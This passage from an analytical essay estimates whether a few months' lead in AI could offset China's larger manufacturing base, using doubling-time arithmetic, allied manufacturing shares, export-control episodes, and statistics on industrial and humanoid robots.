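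| | Robots | Robots its AI can run | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| United States with twice the AI | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| United States with twice the robots | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| China with twice the AI | 5 | 2 | 2 |

At first both countries produce the same amount, with the United States limited by its number of robots and China by its computing power. The country that fixes its shortage sooner moves ahead. Software might make this easier for China, because an algorithm that halved the computing power needed per robot would double Chinese output, and China could copy it from elsewhere. The United States would have to build more robots. But if each robot needed a great deal of computing power and China couldn't obtain chips, most of its robots would stand idle.

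In practice, better AI can get more out of the same machines by scheduling them well or simplifying the product. American AI could close the manufacturing gap this way if it got about 65 per cent more from each factory than Chinese AI did, but that is a lot to expect from an AI lead of only a few months.

### How many months the AI lead is worth

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If industrial output doubled every year, a four-month head start would multiply output by 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. The factor would have to reach 1.65 to offset China's larger manufacturing sector. The table gives the factor for other leads and doubling times.

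| Head start | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 12 months | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Even the six-month AI lead in Kokotajlo's argument would be too short to offset the manufacturing lead if industrial output doubled once a year. His conclusion therefore depends on better AI making industry grow much faster, or on new weapons. A four-month lead would be enough if output doubled about every five and a half months.

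The open-weight lag is an imperfect proxy for the American lead over China. It is relevant because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But a Chinese company may keep its best model private, which would make the real gap smaller, and American companies have unreleased models, which would make it larger. The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run, or how well the model would manage a factory.

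The lead could grow if AI began to speed up its own development, as Kokotajlo expects. The leader might also slow its rival down. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions China takes against them eventually cut Chinese AI progress by 40 per cent.

Theft could shrink an AI lead. In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo calls it "quite plausible" that China could steal the weights of a leading American model, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Rivals can also copy legally. Davidson points out that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph of how performance rose with computing power already made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A leader might also give up its advantage for safety. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American company goes back to build a safer model, and its Chinese rival catches up.

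### When each side would be right

A manufacturing lead would matter more if both AI and industry advanced gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes this view to sceptics, who expect limited computing power to slow AI, factory build times and regulation to slow its use, and the transition to take decades. An AI lead of a few months would then give almost no advantage. Factories would also matter more if a fast software explosion fizzled out and years of building followed, as Davidson suggests, provided the country with the factories could get comparable AI and enough chips early in that period. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance.

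An AI lead would matter more if it stayed wide until factories were doubling every few months, or if a few thousand new weapons could disarm a rival. It would also matter more if the country with the most robots couldn't get the chips to run them.

If the United States led in AI by about four months and industry had a doubling time of a year, China's manufacturing advantage would outweigh the American lead. The slow first doubling in Binder's model strengthens that conclusion. The conclusion would no longer hold if the usable lead grew to about nine months, or if better AI made American factories much more productive than Chinese ones.

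## Whether an AI leader could rely on other countries' factories

More than half of the world's manufacturing takes place outside China and the United States. If American AI could run factories in Germany, Japan and South Korea, the United States might not need a large industrial base of its own.

### Why the trading bloc matters more than the country

Davidson's hyperbolic growth argument, in which bigger economies grow faster, treats each country as self-contained. In the same Forethought essay, he raises the objection that countries trade. A robot maker in one country can use steel from a second and motors from a third, so growth depends on the combined output of the countries that trade with each other. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other countries traded with each other, had the same AI and started at the same time, their combined 75 per cent would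 grow faster than the United States.

Under these assumptions, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then stop trading with the others and still increase its lead. It might not have to stop, because threatening to do so would let it insist on trade deals that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share of world GDP above half, and points out that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Their share of world manufacturing is smaller, according to World Bank figures for 2024. The freight-software company Cargoson reprints those figures by country, and the second row of the table is the total for the euro members.

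| | Share of world manufacturing value added |
|---|---|
| United States | 17.3% |
| Euro area | 13.5% |
| Japan | 5.2% |
| South Korea | 2.5% |
| These four together | about 38% |
| China | 27.7% |

*China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) puts the euro area at around 15 per cent, which would bring the total to 40 per cent. Adding Britain and the rest of the European Union to the total in the table gives about 43 per cent. Including Taiwan and Canada, which the figures leave out, would bring the bloc closer to half.

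The allies together could outproduce China, but they probably couldn't outgrow the whole world without help from countries such as India and Mexico. Against China alone, their factories would make a large difference, giving the American side 2.2 times as much industry as the United States has by itself. If output doubled every year, that increase would equal about 14 months of growth, more than three times the roughly four-month lead that the best American models have over open-weight ones.

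### What it would cost to stop trading

A bloc could produce more than half of world output and still depend on trade. Chipmaking involves many essential steps in different countries, and without trade the United States would have to develop ASML's expertise itself. If a sudden end to trade cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, as Davidson imagines, a leader that had more than half of world output would keep that share and could go on to outgrow the rest.

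That result depends on every country losing the same share of its output. A leader with 60 per cent of world output that lost two-thirds of it would be left with 20 per cent of the original world total. The other countries, which started with 40 per cent, would have to lose more than half of their output for the leader to stay ahead. They might lose much less than that if they made most of the parts and the leader mostly supplied software.

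The leader could instead reduce trade gradually, replacing one foreign supplier at a time. Its output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than with full trade. Davidson thinks this is more plausible than a sudden break.

He also argues that economic dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth. That would be true if output were doubling every few weeks, but at one doubling a year, a country would need about 19 months to recover from a threefold fall in output. An AI leader would therefore depend on other countries most at the start of an industrial explosion, when growth was slowest and the leader had had the least time to replace their factories.

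### German factories run by American AI

Most workers and factories are outside the United States, and Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place there too. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. In his example, American AI instructs workers in Germany on how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build more robots in Germany, and production stays spread across the world from one generation of machines to the next.

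Who profits would depend mostly on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose a German factory adds €100 million of value a year without American AI and €300 million with it. If several AI companies compete, their fee might fall close to the cost of computing, say €20 million. A monopolist could charge nearly all of the extra €200 million. In the last row of the table, an American company has bought the factory, replaced all the workers and pays Germany 30 per cent tax on the profits. All these numbers are invented.

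| Arrangement | Stays in Germany | Goes to American companies |
|---|---|---|
| German owner, competing AI suppliers | €280 million | €20 million |
| German owner, one AI supplier | €100 million | €200 million |
| American owner, no workers | €90 million | €210 million |

GDP would be a poor guide to who benefited. In the last case, the whole €300 million counts as German GDP, although most of it goes to Americans. The owner could also reduce its German taxes by charging its own factory a high fee for AI.

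American companies could not buy the world's factories outright. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion would buy only 0.25% of it each year. The companies would have to build new plants or take shares in existing ones as payment for AI.

Owning a factory also wouldn't guarantee control of it. Whoever owned the factory, the German government could tax it, requisition its output or forbid exports, and the AI company could withdraw its AI. Either could stop production, and the other would struggle to resume it alone. This matters a lot for military purposes, since the United States could count on weapons from a German plant only as long as Germany allowed their export.

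### How exports would spread the technology

Selling AI services and robots abroad would help other countries copy them. A customer can train its own model on the outputs of an AI it rents, or take a robot apart. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop other countries from getting a few machines to study. A single robot would add almost nothing to a rival's output, but a country with many factories to convert could use the design to build many more. China would therefore gain more from copying a robot than a small country would.

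The US government could block such sales, which would lower American income now but raise America's share of output later. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, because American companies would be competing to sell and customers they turned away might go to Chinese suppliers. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Within his argument, he is least certain about how fast technology would spread.

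Every ally that joined such a bloc would add factories, but its engineers would also learn how the new machines worked, and the designs could leak from more places.

### Factories that depend on foreign AI

Countries with many factories could in turn depend on foreign AI. Zhang (2026) argues in *Agent Manufacturing* that control over manufacturing may shift towards whoever supplies the AI that coordinates it. A country with factories but only foreign AI would then have less control over its manufacturing than one that had both. China's "AI + Manufacturing" plan emphasises building a domestic alternative to foreign models, and aims for three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. Few factories depend on such systems yet. Zhang cites a survey of AI agents in industry in which only 9.1 per cent of the systems had deployment-oriented evidence.

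The US government has already shown that it can cut foreigners off from a leading model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

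A factory that relied on Fable 5 would have had almost no warning before losing access to it. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to a slightly older one. The order also affected American companies as much as foreign ones.

Open-weight models weaken this kind of pressure further. Once a manufacturer has downloaded a model and runs it on its own chips, no foreign government can switch it off, though the manufacturer would have to accept AI that was a few months out of date. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a short lag may not matter much yet. If a new product takes 24 months to come off the production line anyway, he said, it hardly matters that a competitor discovered the right material a few months earlier. He expects such leads to matter more, and to compound, as factories become more automated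 and design cycles shorten.

Open-weight models might also fall further behind. Leicht thinks followers keep up partly by imitating the leading models, and he isn't sure those models will stay available to imitate. A country with its own chips and a competent open-weight model could keep its factories running through a ban, but it might still fall behind in a fast industrial explosion.

### What the allies have agreed so far

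Most recent deals between the United States and its industrial allies bring allied money and skills to American soil, as with TSMC's plants in Arizona, which is the reverse of Davidson's German example. In 2025, in return for lower tariffs, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion. The South Korean sum includes $150 billion for shipbuilding, in which the United States is far behind China. The other $200 billion is capped at $20 billion a year, so it would take at least ten years to arrive. Under both deals, the two countries split the returns equally until the investor has recovered its money, and the United States takes 90 per cent after that.

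The first projects were much smaller. Japan and the United States announced the first three Japanese ones in February 2026. They came to about $36 billion, under 7 per cent of the pledge, and most of that was for a gas power plant. In shipbuilding, the South Korean company Hanwha bought a yard in Philadelphia for $100 million in 2024 and later announced a $5 billion plan to raise its output from one or two ships a year to as many as 20. The United States can't easily order warships from South Korean yards instead, because American law has long barred the navy from buying ships built abroad unless the president makes an exception.

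Allied factories make some weapons under licence. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, for example, makes American Patriot interceptor missiles in Japan. In 2024 it was making about 30 a year. The plant had room to make more, but a shortage of seekers, the part that guides the missile to its target, held up plans to do so. Boeing makes the seekers in the United States, and the plant couldn't increase production until Boeing supplied more of them.

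Agreements about AI have also been fragile. Leicht says that a technology deal between Britain and the United States faltered after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI also pulled back from the data centres it had planned as part of the deal, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht thinks allies would do better to bargain with AI companies directly. An ally would host a large data centre, and the company would guarantee customers there the same access to new models that American customers get. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting that ally off. Leicht acknowledges that this is still mostly hypothetical.

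### What could break the arrangement

Japan and South Korea import nearly all their oil and gas, and much of what their factories use arrives by sea. If a Chinese blockade took both countries out of the bloc, the United States and the euro area would have about 31 per cent of world manufacturing. That is still more than China has, but a country whose output doubled every year could make up the difference in less than two months. Losing the euro area would be worse, since the United States, Japan and South Korea would have only 25 per cent. That could happen without a blockade if European governments refused to take part.

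Other countries might refuse to manufacture for an AI leader because they want AI of their own. Leicht estimates that a group of allied countries could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, using some three million advanced chips. They would need to get those chips from American companies, and would probably need American AI coding tools to get started. The US government could withhold both, or retaliate by imposing tariffs and sharing less intelligence. The allies could respond by restricting the chipmaking machines and memory chips that American companies need. Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, partly because governments are unlikely to pay for it. He would rather the allies specialised in what they do well and traded it for American AI, though he worries that both sides could move away from such an arrangement.

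A more likely problem is that allies would help but ask for a larger share. They have about 55 per cent of the bloc's manufacturing, which would give them leverage if they bargained together, although each has less than the United States. They would also have reason to worry about being outgrown later. Davidson points out that if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A German or Japanese government that expected this might insist on part-ownership of the new factories, or on permanent access to the AI, before it let American companies reorganise its industry. If the talks lasted more than a few months, open-weight models might by then be as good as the American AI offered at the start.

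## National statistics on manufacturing capacity and China's share

The head start the United States would need depends on how much larger Chinese industry is, and the ratio of 1.65 used so far is only one estimate. It compares value added at market exchange rates. This is the usual way to compare countries' manufacturing, but it measures what factories earn rather than what they can build. By gross output, the full value of what factories sell, including bought inputs, China is about three times as large as the United States. In steel it is about twelve times as large. If output doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of 8.6 months to match China by value added, 20 months by gross output and 3.6 years by steel.

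### Why the same output gives different national shares

Suppose countries A and B each make 1,000 identical machine tools a year. In A, each machine sells for $100,000, and one company makes it from raw materials that cost $40,000. Prices in B are a fifth lower at the market exchange rate, so the machine sells for $80,000 and the materials cost $32,000. In B, a parts maker buys the materials and sells finished parts for $60,000 to an assembler, which sells the machine.

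| Measure | Country A | Country B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines made | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Value added at market exchange rates | $60 million | $48 million | 44% |
| Value added at A's prices | $60 million | $60 million | 50% |
| Gross output | $100 million | $140 million | 58% |

Value added at market exchange rates understates B because its prices are lower. Purchasing-power measures correct for this by valuing the same goods at the same price everywhere. Gross output overstates B because it counts parts twice, once when the parts maker sells them and again in the finished machine. Counting machines works here only because they are identical. Tonnage figures count a tonne of girders the same as a tonne of turbine alloy, and adding ships to microchips requires prices.

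Adjusting for prices could raise China's figure substantially. Chinese factories added 33.55 trillion yuan of value in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *China*. At the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is $4.66 trillion, or 1.6 times the American figure. If goods that cost a dollar in the United States cost five yuan in China (an invented rate), the same output would be worth $6.7 trillion, or 2.3 times the American figure. The published purchasing-power rate for the whole Chinese economy would make the ratio larger still, but it also covers rents and haircuts, which are cheap in poorer countries for reasons mostly unrelated to factories.

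### China's share on the main measures

In 2004, China produced under 9 per cent of the world's manufacturing value added. By 2023 it produced 28 per cent, more than the United States, Japan and Germany combined, according to *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, a set of charts from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The World Bank extended its manufacturing data to 2025 in July 2026, according to Our World in Data. Reporter.gr's *Οι κορυφαίες βιομηχανικές δυνάμεις του κόσμου* gives China's share for 2025 as 27 per cent, ten percentage points more than either the United States or the European Union. The combined share of the United States, the European Union and Japan fell from 59 per cent in 2005 to 39 per cent in 2025.

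United Nations figures are slightly higher for China, at 29 per cent in 2023, as Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* reports.

The best-known case for Chinese dominance uses gross output. *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower*, by the economist Richard Baldwin of the IMD business school, used OECD data for 2020 and found that China made 35 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by this measure and the United States 11 per cent. Baldwin chose the title because China produced more than the next nine countries combined. By value added, China's lead over the United States in the same data is a little under two to one. Baldwin attributes the difference to China's specialisation in industries such as electronics, which buy unusually large amounts of parts and materials. Part of the lead in gross output therefore comes from counting the same parts more than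 once.

| Measure | Year | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, World Bank | 2024 | 27.7% | 17.3% | Cargoson |
| Value added, United Nations | 2023 | 29% | about 17% | Voronoi |
| Gross output, OECD | 2020 | 35% | 11% | Baldwin |
| Manufactured exports | 2024 | 20% | 7.9% | Voronoi |

China's rise was also very fast. By gross output, it passed Germany in 1998, Japan in 2005 and the United States in 2008. Baldwin points out that the United States took most of a century to reach the top, whereas China replaced it in 15 or 20 years. According to CSIS, Chinese manufacturing grew by an average of 12 per cent a year from 1995 to 2015, doubling about every six years. An industrial explosion would be at least six times faster than that.

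Some organisations combine size and quality in a single index, and a country's rank depends heavily on what the index includes. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) publishes a Competitive Industrial Performance index that covers a country's capacity to produce and export, its technological upgrading and its impact on the world. Germany came first in the 2020 edition, with China close behind (UNIDO, *Germany still leads the world in industrial competitiveness*, 2020). UNIDO reported no change in the top five in a later edition. But when UNIDO adjusted its 2018 index for carbon dioxide emissions, China dropped from third to 20th.

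An index from the Chinese Academy of Engineering and two other Chinese institutes even puts the United States well ahead, with a score of 191 for 2024. Germany, China and Japan each scored between 120 and 140 (Li, 2025, *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power*). These indices are better guides to how well a country's manufacturers compete than to how much they could build, since Germany can top such a list with a small fraction of China's factories.

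### Whether China's share is still rising

In *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, Baldwin (2025) revisits the question with OECD data up to 2022. China still manufactured more than the next eight producers combined, but its share had fallen by almost a percentage point since 2020, while the American share had risen by nearly half a point. Baldwin concludes that China's share climbed steeply until about 2015 and then levelled off. Two years that include the pandemic are weak evidence of a decline, but the levelling-off covers a longer period.

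China's manufacturing value added rose by about 6 per cent in yuan between 2021 and 2024, but fell in dollars because the yuan weakened. World Bank data on TheGlobalEconomy.com's page *China* show it peaking at $4.91 trillion in 2021 and standing at $4.66 trillion in 2024. A dollar bought about 6.45 yuan in 2021 and 7.2 in 2024.

The volume of goods has probably grown faster than that. China's statistics bureau reported that industrial output in the first five months of 2026 was 5.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Manila Times' *China's industrial output sees growth extended in Jan-May period* (2026). If the official volume figures are about right, falling prices have hidden much of the growth. If a robot factory cuts its prices by a tenth and makes the same number of robots, it adds less to China's measured share.

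China's industry minister said that the country would contribute over 30 per cent of world manufacturing growth between 2021 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *China drives over 30% of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (2025). China already makes 28 to 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output, so even this official claim suggests that its share has been fairly stable in recent years.

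UNIDO has forecast that China will reach 45 per cent of world manufacturing by 2030 and that the United States will fall to 11 per cent. ITIF's *A New Study Finds the US Share of Global Manufacturing Will Fall*, from an American think tank that favours industrial policy, repeats the forecast without explaining its method. To go from 27.7 per cent in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2030, Chinese manufacturing would have to grow about 13 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. World manufacturing grew by 2.9 per cent in 2024, according to the United Nations' *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics 2025*. If China grew at 5.4 per cent a year and other countries at about 2 per cent, with no change in relative prices, China would have around 32 per cent by 2030. The 45 per cent forecast may use different prices or a different definition of industry, so it shouldn't be compared directly with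 the World Bank's 28 per cent.

UNIDO's more recent *Industrial Development Report 2026* uses scenarios that run to 2050. The Pardee Institute's *UNIDO Industrial Development Report 2026* describes the scenarios' purpose as exploring how developing countries could advance through industry, which is a different question from who will have the most factories in 2030.

### Machines, metals and electricity

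A better measure for an industrial explosion would be a country's capacity to produce the goods that go into new factories. Total value added includes beer, clothing and medicines, which are much less useful for building a robot plant than the machinery and metals that Binder's model requires. China's share of total manufacturing is also misleading, because China makes over half of the world's textiles, according to Baldwin, but only about a quarter of its vehicles and vehicle parts by gross output.

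China's lead is largest in basic materials. It made about a billion tonnes of steel in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States made about 80 million. China also makes nearly half of the world's metal castings by weight, and the United States makes less than a tenth. China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools by value, and the United States again makes less than a tenth. These figures are rough, and China's share of machine tools would probably be higher if measured by the number of machines, because Chinese machines tend to be cheaper and less precise than German or Japanese ones.

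The United States is closer to China in electricity than in steel, but the electricity gap might take longer to close. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 and the United States about 4,400. At the pace of Binder's transition model, the United States would need nearly five years to generate as much as China does now. It could catch up in steel sooner if steelmaking expanded quickly enough.

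China supplies 70 per cent of the world's wind-power equipment and 80 per cent of its solar-module equipment, according to *读懂中国制造的世界价值* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the state news agency Xinhua. The essay promotes Chinese industry and gives no source for these numbers. If they are close to correct, a rival that wanted to expand with solar power would have to buy from China or build up its own suppliers first.

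China is strong in electronics overall but weak in some of the most important products. According to CSIS, electronics rose from under 9 per cent of China's exports in 1995 to 24 per cent in 2020. But China still imports critical chipmaking equipment, and its first domestically developed large airliner, the C919, relies heavily on parts from the United States and elsewhere. Liu and Zhang themselves list high-end German machine tools and precision products from Japan and South Korea among China's imports.

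The United States and its allies do better as a group in advanced industries. China makes nearly a quarter of world output in these industries, according to ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026). ITIF's *2026 Hamilton Index* (2026) puts the share of OECD countries, which include the United States and most of its allies, at 58 per cent in 2022, down from 64 per cent in 2012. The index measures value added in ten sectors, one of which is information technology and information services, so some of the 58 per cent comes from companies that make no physical goods.

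China's advantage is therefore greatest in making large amounts of metal, power equipment and ordinary machinery, while the allies are stronger in expensive machines that other factories need in small numbers. An automated economy would need both. The allies might find it easier to copy their own best machines than China would to invent equivalents, but they would still need the metal and electricity to build many of them.

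### Idle factories and overcapacity

Output figures can understate what factories could make in an emergency. Official estimates put capacity utilisation, the share of potential output that factories produce, at around three-quarters in both China and the United States. If Chinese factories went from 75 to 90 per cent, their output would rise by a fifth, about as much as in three months of growth at one doubling a year. American factories could do the same, so idle capacity changes the ratio between the countries only if one has more of it or can restart it faster. Some idle plants are obsolete, but "potential output" usually assumes normal working hours, so factories running round the clock, as in Binder's faster cases, could exceed it.

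Economists who complain about Chinese overcapacity mean that China makes more than it can sell at home at a profit. According to CSIS, the Chinese government spent over 1.7 per cent of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, more than four times the American share. This support often attracts too many firms, which then cut prices and sell the surplus abroad.

Much of this problem is commercial rather than physical. A subsidised motor factory that loses money can still supply motors for robots, and spare plants would become useful if demand for machines surged. But subsidies that keep wasteful plants open do slow growth in the rest of the economy, because those plants use more steel and electricity per motor.

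### Foreign buyers and imported inputs

Deloitte's *Global impacts of Chinese overcapacity* reports that Chinese goods exports grew by 35 per cent between 2019 and 2023, over 10 percentage points more than the economy in nominal terms. This suggests growing dependence on foreign buyers. Baldwin's figures seem to show the opposite, with exports falling from 18 per cent of manufacturing output in 2004 to 13 per cent in 2020. *China's globalisation paradox*, by Baldwin, argues that a country that sells so much at home is less vulnerable to tariffs than many people in Washington assume.

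The 13 per cent figure makes China look more self-sufficient than it is, because it divides exports by gross output. If country B in the example above exported every machine it made, exports would be only 57 per cent of its gross output, because gross output counts the parts twice. Baldwin's figure also predates most of the export growth that Deloitte describes. His point about the long-run trend still holds, because the method is the same in both years.

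In an industrial explosion, losing imports would be more serious than losing foreign customers. China is a net importer of farm products, fuel and minerals, which it pays for by exporting manufactured goods. Baldwin found that American manufacturing relied about three times as heavily on Chinese production in 2020 as Chinese manufacturing did on American production, counting the inputs that suppliers buy from their own suppliers.

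### How far to trust the figures

Chinese officials have sometimes had reasons to exaggerate output. In 2018, the government of Inner Mongolia admitted that it had overstated the region's industrial output for 2016 by hundreds of billions of yuan. Statistics can also understate output. According to World Bank notes reproduced in Our World in Data's *Share of manufacturing in gross domestic product (GDP)*, many developing countries survey firms infrequently, and small or tax-evading businesses often fail to report what they make.

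Steel and electricity figures offer a partial check, because a billion tonnes of steel would be hard to fabricate when other countries record the ore they export to China. Even a fairly large error in value added would have a modest effect on the head start. If the official figures overstated Chinese manufacturing by 10 per cent, the true ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.65, and the United States would need a head start of 7 months instead of 8.6.

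## Counts of industrial and humanoid robots

China's lead over the United States is much larger in robots than in manufacturing value added. Most factory robots are fixed arms that repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same seam on every car. Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024 and 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which summarises the yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. The United States came second with almost 38,500, while Japan installed 36,200 and Germany fewer than 25,000 (Exame, 2026, citing the same count). About 5 million industrial robots were operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

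Comparing a single year's installations overstates China's lead in total robot stock, because its boom is recent. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the Chinese stock at about 2 million. The United States has 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026), which implies a stock of roughly 400,000 for its approximately 13 million manufacturing workers. China would have five times as many robots, and if the stock doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of 2.3 years to match it, compared with the 3.2 years implied by the ratio of installations.

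The gap in robot installations between China and the United States is widest in the industries that make machines. China's metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44 per cent more than the year before, while the same industry in the United States installed about 3,000. More than a third of new robots in the United States went to carmakers.

### Why China's robot density appeared to collapse

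The IFR ranked China third in the world in robot density for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to China Services Info. For 2024, the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* ranks China 22nd, with 166.

The IFR's figure for China fell from 470 to 166 robots per 10,000 workers because the IFR switched to updated employment figures from China's statistics bureau, which count far more workers, and not because China scrapped a large number of robots. With two million robots, a density of 166 implies a workforce of about 120 million, while 470 implies only 43 million. The older employment figures presumably left out most people who work for small private firms. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) uses the bureau's economic census and gives densities of 193 for China in 2025 and 323 for the United States.

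The new data also contradict the IFR's widely known *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022), which gave China 322 robots per 10,000 workers in 2021. The IFR now says that China's density rose by 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, which implies only about 78 in 2020. On that basis, China has never come close to overtaking the United States. The old numbers still circulate. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a CSIS study, gives 166 in one passage and 470 in another, and uses the higher figure to show that American factories are less automated.

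China has few robots per worker, so its output still depends mostly on people. To run its factories without workers, it would have to replace about nine times as many people as the United States would, starting with five times as many robots.

### Who makes the robots and their parts

A country that buys its robots from abroad could lose its supply just when it wanted to expand. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots that factories in China installed in 2025, or 55 per cent, according to IFR (2026). That share was down from 57 per cent in 2024 because foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27 per cent and Chinese suppliers' by 15 per cent.

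Chinese robot makers do best in industries that have only recently begun to automate. In 2024 they supplied all the robots in China's textile industry and 80 per cent in food and beverages, but only 31 per cent in car making, where Japanese and European firms have decades of experience. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have reasons to inflate such numbers, since subsidies depend on them. They regard exports as a better test. China's share of world exports of industrial robots rose from 5.9 per cent in 2020 to 16.7 per cent in 2024.

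The United States is in a much weaker position. None of the ten largest industrial robot companies is based there, and American factories import most of their robots from Japan and Germany. As long as those allies kept selling, the United States could keep automating without Chinese robots.

The same countries dominate the most precise parts, although Chinese suppliers are catching up.

| Part | What it does | Leading foreign makers | China's position |
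|---|---|---|---|
| Reducer | Gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan) | Leaderdrive and others sell widely in China |
| Servo motor | Moves a joint to an exact position | Yaskawa (Japan), Siemens (Germany) | Inovance is a major supplier |
| Bearing | Lets a joint turn smoothly under load | SKF (Sweden), Schaeffler (Germany), NSK (Japan) | Very large output of ordinary types, weaker in the most precise |
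| Controller | Computer that coordinates the joints | Fanuc and Yaskawa (Japan), KUKA (Germany) | Estun and Inovance make their own |

The Chinese appliance maker Midea has owned KUKA since 2017, and Chinese companies make most of the magnets used in robot motors.

Nearby suppliers make Chinese robots cheap. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis estimates the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. For humanoids, Bank of America put the parts for a Chinese model at $35,000 in 2025, while Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to produce, according to Fortune (2026). At those costs, a Chinese company could build more than twice as many robots for the same money, though some of the difference would disappear if Western firms built robots in large numbers.

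### How many humanoid robots companies have shipped

The IFR's totals cover industrial robots, and humanoids are still few by comparison. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate of 16,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, most of them by Chinese firms. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports another count, in which Chinese firms shipped about 14,400, or 84.7 per cent of the world total. That implies a world total of about 17,000, close to the first estimate.

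Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 disagree. WAM (2026) reports 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and The Standard reports over 22,000 from another firm, Counterpoint. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted over 19,000 from China alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest figure, over 40,000 from China, which comes from a Chinese industry group, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

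| Count for January to June 2026 | World shipments | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | at least 86% (the five largest firms, all Chinese) |
| IDC | about 24,000, implied by the share | 77.9% |
| Committee of 100 | about 41,000, implied by the share | 97% |

Most of the difference between the first two counts comes from AgiBot and Unitree. Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, while Counterpoint counts 9,700 and over 7,000.

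The Committee of 100's figure is harder to believe. By Counterpoint's count, the five largest makers shipped about 19,000 robots, so the smaller Chinese firms would have had to ship another 21,000. Liao points out that the committee didn't disclose its method. It may count wheeled machines that others leave out, or robots that have left the factory but haven't reached a customer. The definition matters even for a single company. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

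China's share is also uncertain. IDC's figures imply that about 5,400 robots came from the rest of the world, while Smart Analytics Global's imply fewer than 600. China leads by a wide margin on every count, but its output could be anywhere from 3.5 to more than 30 times that of all other countries combined.

### What the humanoids do

Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. The share used for factory work may be lower, because "commercial" can include robots that greet visitors.

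Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots from July to September 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from robots that serve or guide the public. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree sold mainly to researchers, educators and entertainers. Manufacturing and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

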